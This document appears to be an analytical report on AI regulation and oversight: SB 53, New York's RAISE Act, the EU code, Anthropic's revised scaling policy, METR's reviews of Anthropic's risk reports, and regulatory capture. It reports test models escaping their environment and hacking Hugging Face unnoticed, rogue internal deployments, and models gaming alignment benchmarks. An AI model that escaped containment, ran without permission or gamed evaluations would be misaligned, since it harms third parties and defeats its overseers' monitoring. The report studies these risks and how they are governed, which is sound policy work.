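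An early dispute showed how hard such laws could be to apply. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said that the framework's wording had been ambiguous, and that it required the disputed safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A court might reject that reading, but it would have to interpret a rule that OpenAI wrote and can change.

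In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the incident did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules. Under the statute, loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone, and deception by a model only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators wrote those definitions, so the gap did not come from deferring to OpenAI's framework. The EU code is broader because it lists cyberattacks among the incidents to report within five days, but it is less clear how it applies to an experimental model that has not been put on the European market.

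In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. It also proposed that the law cover incidents in which, essentially, a model gets past another organisation's security and compromises its confidential information. This definition fits what had just happened to Hugging Face, but it would not obviously cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research. If legislators adopt the wording, they will close one gap in the law by relying on a developer's definition.

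California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack that November, as he announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53. Those laws long predate AI and do not depend on a developer's thresholds, but they mostly apply after something has gone wrong, which a framework is meant to prevent.

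The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates a rule-writing office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will fund the office, much as Washington Mutual helped fund the OTS. But the department will divide the office's costs among them, so if one developer left New York, the others would owe more and the office would lose no funding. Developers also cannot switch to another New York regulator, whereas Countrywide was able to switch to the OTS. The office therefore has less reason than the OTS had to try to please the companies it oversees.

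### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to wording quoted by PC Gamer. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer bound it to pause unilaterally. The new Anthropic *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds regular reports on the danger Anthropic's models pose and provides for outside review of those reports.

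Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is serious, because a careful company that stops alone may only give careless ones the lead. But it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded such commitments were worthless.

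SB 53 was in force by then, but it did not prevent this. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the California law. A developer can so keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that binds it. The outcome would have been much the same if the promise had been in the binding document, as the next table shows.

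| When a developer rewrites its framework, must it... | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| send it to the regulator? | Yes, unredacted, within five business days of approving it | No | Only if the new office makes a rule requiring it |
| publish it? | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes, with a justification, within 30 days | Same as SB 53 |
| get permission? | No | No | No |
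| meet a minimum standard? | Yes: it must be "state-of-the-art" and keep risks acceptable | None for thresholds or safeguards | None for thresholds or safeguards |

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model helps at least 40 percent of untrained volunteers complete a dangerous laboratory task, and its new model helps 45 percent. Releasing the model without the safeguards would violate SB 53. But the developer would appear to comply if it first raised the threshold to 60 percent, did not mislead anyone about the risk, and published the change with a justification within 30 days, which could be after the release.

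In Europe the company would have to log the change, explain it and convince the AI Office that a model at 45 percent was still acceptably safe. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, consider it a safeguard that developers must set their risk tiers in advance and cannot adjust them to suit a release. That is true within any one version of a framework, but companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in roughly the last three months of that period.

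The EU code also contains a stopping rule, under which a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic signed the code, so it remained subject to this rule after it dropped its own. The code does not settle whether a company may call a risk acceptable because its competitors would create the same risk anyway, which was the main point of Anthropic's argument.

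### How this differs from banks' internal models

Developers' frameworks have the same basic weakness as banks' internal models under Basel II, because the firm that estimates the risk gains from a low estimate. In other respects, developers have more freedom than the banks did.

| | Internal model under Basel II | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates the risk | The bank | The developer |
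| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The Basel Committee: capital for all but one year in 1,000 | The developer, subject in the EU to the Commission |
| Common formula | Yes | None |
| Past losses to test against | Decades of defaults | A few incidents and no catastrophe on the scale the laws address |
| Approval before use | The supervisor | None |
| Check that ignores the firm's estimate | In the United States, the leverage ratio | None |

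The second row matters most because an AI developer chooses both how to measure risk and what standard the measurement must meet. A bank could understate its default rate, but it could not decide that its capital only had to cover losses in nine years out of ten.

The lack of data makes errors in AI risk assessments harder to expose. The FDIC's staff could doubt Basel II before the crisis because they had twenty years of bank losses to compare with the formula's results. There is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. Regulators could also see how widely banks disagreed about the risk of identical mortgages. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison by asking several developers to judge the same openly available model under their own frameworks.

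The laws do use crude measures that resemble the leverage ratio, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. But these measures only determine which developers the rules cover, not how safe a model has to be.

This lack of data is also the best argument for relying on developers. A legislature that wrote its own threshold for biological risk in 2025 would have been guessing, and its guess would soon have been out of date. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Only a handful of models had reached that level when the act passed, but the code's chairs cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the problem as a dilemma between acting too early, which could entrench bad policy, and acting too late. They propose letting companies design their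 own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence and giving government the means to verify it.

Publishing developers' frameworks and policies has already done some good. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the framework was public, and Anthropic's critics could compare its policies line by line. Bank supervisors' findings, by contrast, stayed confidential for years. But SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. It also exempts their reports on the risks of internal use from the state's public records law, and internal use was the source of the danger in July 2026.

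That episode also weakens the claim that developers know best. Bonta's complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it days later. Citigroup's chief executive had also been unaware of much of his bank's mortgage exposure. A regulator that relies on a firm's knowledge will miss the risks the firm doesn't know about.

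Making frameworks binding may also lead developers to write them more vaguely. A regulator can show that a developer broke a promise to apply a specific safeguard at a specific score, but can rarely show that it failed to take "appropriate measures". The $1 million penalty is only 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, but lawyers will still prefer the vaguer wording. New York's act requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", while California's requires only a description of their approach. Whether New York's wording produces more precise thresholds will depend on how much detail the new office insists on.

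## Outside reviewers of AI risk and their dependence on the developers

The new AI laws leave developers to judge most of their own risks, so outsiders can check little unless a developer gives them access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He named METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal and answers its title question with a flat no. METR's reviews of Anthropic that year are better evidence, because METR had much more access for some than for others.

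### A review based on one document

The first main section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out. Anthropic reasoned that its models were unlikely to be capable of serious harm in secret, that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it was wrong.

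*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's main reason for accepting the low rating will therefore weaken as models improve.

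METR based this review solely on the internal version of the risk report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all its conclusions. Reviewers who know a company can veto their work may soften it in advance, though this review is critical and shows little sign of that.

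An outsider could probably have made METR's main criticism from the public report, which set out Anthropic's claims one by one. But the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even with the internal version, METR was checking Anthropic's conclusions against Anthropic's own account. It had learned more in March, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

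Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in the same risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges there. A company interested only in reassuring the public would be unlikely to have published this. But outsiders had no obvious way to discover the gap while it lasted.

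### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

Another section of the risk report dealt with AI that helps to build better AI, which could make progress too fast for companies or governments to manage. METR had already criticised Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

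In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but few readers would have guessed from it that the number was so close to two.

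METR then made its own estimate, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean if the index had previously risen by 10 points a year.

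| Analysis of the index | Pace compared with before | Points gained in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 19 (15 to 28) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 11 to 29 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 14 |

The confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, so it understates the uncertainty. The figure was lower when METR included other developers, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models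 at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive. Keeping this information from rivals may well make the public safer, but Anthropic also profits from it, so the redactions don't show which reason mattered more.

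Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She wrote that if evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a competent investigation from a friendly one. She thought METR had come close to her ideal in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and that a careful reader could interpret those findings about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment did not have enough evidence to do the same.

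Outsiders could see that released models were improving quickly, but not when Anthropic's staff had begun using each model or how the unreleased ones scored. In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the outside group Redwood Research, doubted Anthropic's claim that a new model made its employees four times as productive and asked for a third party to survey the staff. METR later collected informal polls in which employees said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It treated these as very loose evidence, and its estimate of a twofold speedup in the company's progress suggests that Redwood's caution was justified.

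### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic had revised its safety framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress since its previous risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available in July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold by then.

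On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It could therefore announce this without conceding that it had been wrong in August.

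The timing suggests that METR's criticism may have had some effect, but Anthropic also had newer data and a legal reason to be frank, since investors can sue over a misleading share offering. Anthropic had written the threshold and decided when it had been met. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

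### METR's ties to the companies it reviews

Earlier in the year, METR had studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. The terms of this study differed from those of the later reviews of Anthropic.

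| | Four developers, February–March 2026 | Misalignment, October 2026 | Research speed-up, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's access | Internal models and confidential information | The internal risk report | Internal data and interviews |
| METR used unreleased models | Yes | No | No |
| Company's control | Could withdraw silently before approving disclosures | Could redact or veto | Could redact non-public information |
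| Material removed | Some supporting details | None | Most of the most informative evidence |

METR was unusually open about how it had dealt with the four companies. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this influenced the option to withdraw silently and its decisions about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions. New York Fed examiners had described a similar reluctance to press the banks whose cooperation they needed. METR's account is the clearest documented example in AI of the relationships Kwak describes, although a need for access could produce the same behaviour without any friendship.

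Friendship may also play a part. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR also helped develop the kind of safety framework under which Anthropic writes its risk reports, so it might be slow to question the whole approach. But its staff could share developers' assumptions without being lenient. They twice found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions, and in October they trusted Anthropic's safeguards less than the company did.

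The financial ties are harder to assess. METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations but gets free access to their models. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits there is no proof. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, so losing any one small donor would probably not endanger it.

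Gyges's best argument is that METR has less power than a bank supervisor. A supervisor works for the government and can demand records, while METR has to leave if Anthropic withdraws its permission. METR also has only about 35 employees. But resident bank examiners had legal powers and still deferred to the banks, so giving METR the same authority would not by itself make it a tough reviewer.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, although Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate.

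### The British and American government institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Neither government initially gave its institute the power to demand a model from a developer. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

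Both institutes hired people who knew the companies well. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had led research at OpenAI and founded the organisation from which METR later split off. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, moved in the other direction and joined Anthropic in 2025.

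These moves give developers and institutes much shared experience, but they are weak evidence of leniency, since past jobs in finance had only a small effect on how strongly Dutch supervisors identified with the industry. A safety researcher who leaves OpenAI for the government may also feel closer to other safety researchers than to the company. That could make her strict about the dangers the field already studies and slow to notice others.

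| | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Senior staff came from developers, and a director left for one | Staff see risks as developers do because of this shared background |
| Status | Developers build the models and employ many leading researchers | Government testers defer to those researchers' judgement |
| Relationships | Early access depended on voluntary agreements | Institutes softened findings in order to keep their access |

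Government policy, rather than any of these mechanisms, explains some of the institutes' closeness to developers. The Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI officials who help developers may be following instructions, as OCC officials were when they promoted national banks. On the day Britain renamed its institute, it announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The government was thus promoting a company whose models its institute tested, although the agreement does not show that the tests became easier.

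Governments have supplied testing methods as well as adopting them from companies. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for testing models, which METR and other evaluators adopted. METR is also a partner of the British institute, belongs to NIST's AI safety consortium and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. These ties save small agencies from developing everything themselves, but they also mean that a government's second opinion may rest on some of the same methods as METR's, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

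### Two studies of capture in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) looks for capture through 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and nobody approached for them worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The table lists the routes of influence that came up most often.

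| Route of industry influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Intellectual or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

AI companies set the agenda partly by persuading officials which harms matter and by promoting their own practices as the model for regulation. One think-tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The executive said this more than a year before California and the EU built their rules around similar frameworks. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics, which it knows far better and can produce at will.

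Status influenced politicians in two ways. Some executives dismissed outside experts as out of date and claimed that only people who build AI understand it. Some elected officials, according to one interviewee, wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak says financial regulators identified with finance. There was little regulation to enforce at the time, so the interviews could not show how examiners behave after years of contact with developers.

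The numbers are counts of interviews in which an expert considered a route important, not of how often it changed a policy. The researchers showed interviewees a list of routes, which probably led them to mention some they otherwise would not have. The sample was small and recruited partly through personal referrals. Most experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that it was. The experts also named 14 goals for regulation, so they had no common standard of the public interest for judging it.

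Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew on public evidence instead. They collected 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were attempts to control the narrative, such as arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and evasion or disputed readings of laws, such as those on copyright and privacy.

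This method gives other researchers material they can check, which anonymous interviews do not. But journalists write about public quarrels and lobbying far more often than about an examiner who decides not to ask another question. Articles about summits will contain many arguments over regulation. A case also counts if it fits a pattern, whether or not any official changed a decision. A company that breaks copyright law may harm the public without influencing a regulator. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 249 cases are mostly evidence of industry action, and researchers still have to do the harder work of linking that action to a harmful change in policy.

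### Exaggerated danger or exaggerated safety

Critics disagree about which of the industry's ideas officials are likely to absorb. Some think developers' warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from harms that are already happening. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, argues that corporate initiatives and technical research have set the priorities of AI safety and left such harms out. When Britain renamed its institute in 2025, it said the institute would focus on security, not on bias or freedom of speech. That fits the critics' account, but it was also a political decision by a government that wanted closer ties with AI companies, and governments had worried about weapons and cyberattacks long before Anthropic existed.

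Others worry more about developers' confidence in their own safeguards. Cotra, for instance, points out that companies report good results on alignment benchmarks although their models may just have learned to do well on them. METR's October review supports this concern, because the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public report was less favourable to its monitoring. An official who read only that report would have thought too well of the monitoring, even if she was deeply worried about catastrophe.

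The two complaints are compatible, since an agency could take its list of dangers from developers and also accept their assurances that those dangers are under control. But researchers most often recorded other arguments, which don't depend on claims about extinction or on faith in safeguards. Birhane and colleagues mainly found the claim that regulation is unnecessary or harmful, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies warning that rules would make the United States lose its race with China.

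A third group fears that regulation itself will serve the largest companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know little about AI will turn to dominant firms for advice and may write rules that suit those firms. This is close to Stigler's theory. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and most of the experts expected capture to produce weak rules or none. But one company can want both stricter and weaker rules. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill would have strengthened an existing proposal in some respects, weakened it in others, and overridden a good deal of state law.

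### Staff, money, access and rival reviewers

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials don't have to rely on developers to explain their own numbers. It also matters who pays the experts, and companies have funded some technical posts in government. One former congressional staffer thought that offices with more technical staff were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Those staff might have absorbed the industry's view, or they might have spotted badly drafted rules. Paying them with public money would at least remove one reason to suspect industry influence.

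Independent money is scarce because many people willing to pay for AI safety became rich through AI. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no money that would give a funder control over its findings. But its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Disclosure lets readers judge the risk, but the evaluator still depends on the donors. A compulsory levy on developers, like the one planned in New York, would provide funding that does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

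METR said that any of the four developers in its study could have withdrawn without the public knowing. A legal right of access would deal with that problem. The law could also let someone other than the developer decide which redactions are justified. Evidence too sensitive to publish could go to a government agency in confidence, as bank records do. That would help officials more than the public, who would then have to trust the agency as well as METR. Access is also of limited use to evaluators who lack skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported.

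Two teams could examine the same confidential evidence separately and publish their estimates before seeing each other's, which would show how much a conclusion depends on one team's judgement. If one team found a speed-up of 1.3 and the other 3, readers would learn how uncertain the estimate is, which is hard to judge now because of the redactions. Anthropic already works with METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others. But as long as the developer chooses its reviewers, it can drop a strict one, much as Countrywide replaced its supervisors by changing its charter. If a public body assigned the reviewers, the developer could not do this.

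More reviewers would also give attackers more places to look for a developer's secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believed the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. A public body that assigned reviewers would therefore have to check their security as well as their independence, and small organisations might struggle to pay for both.
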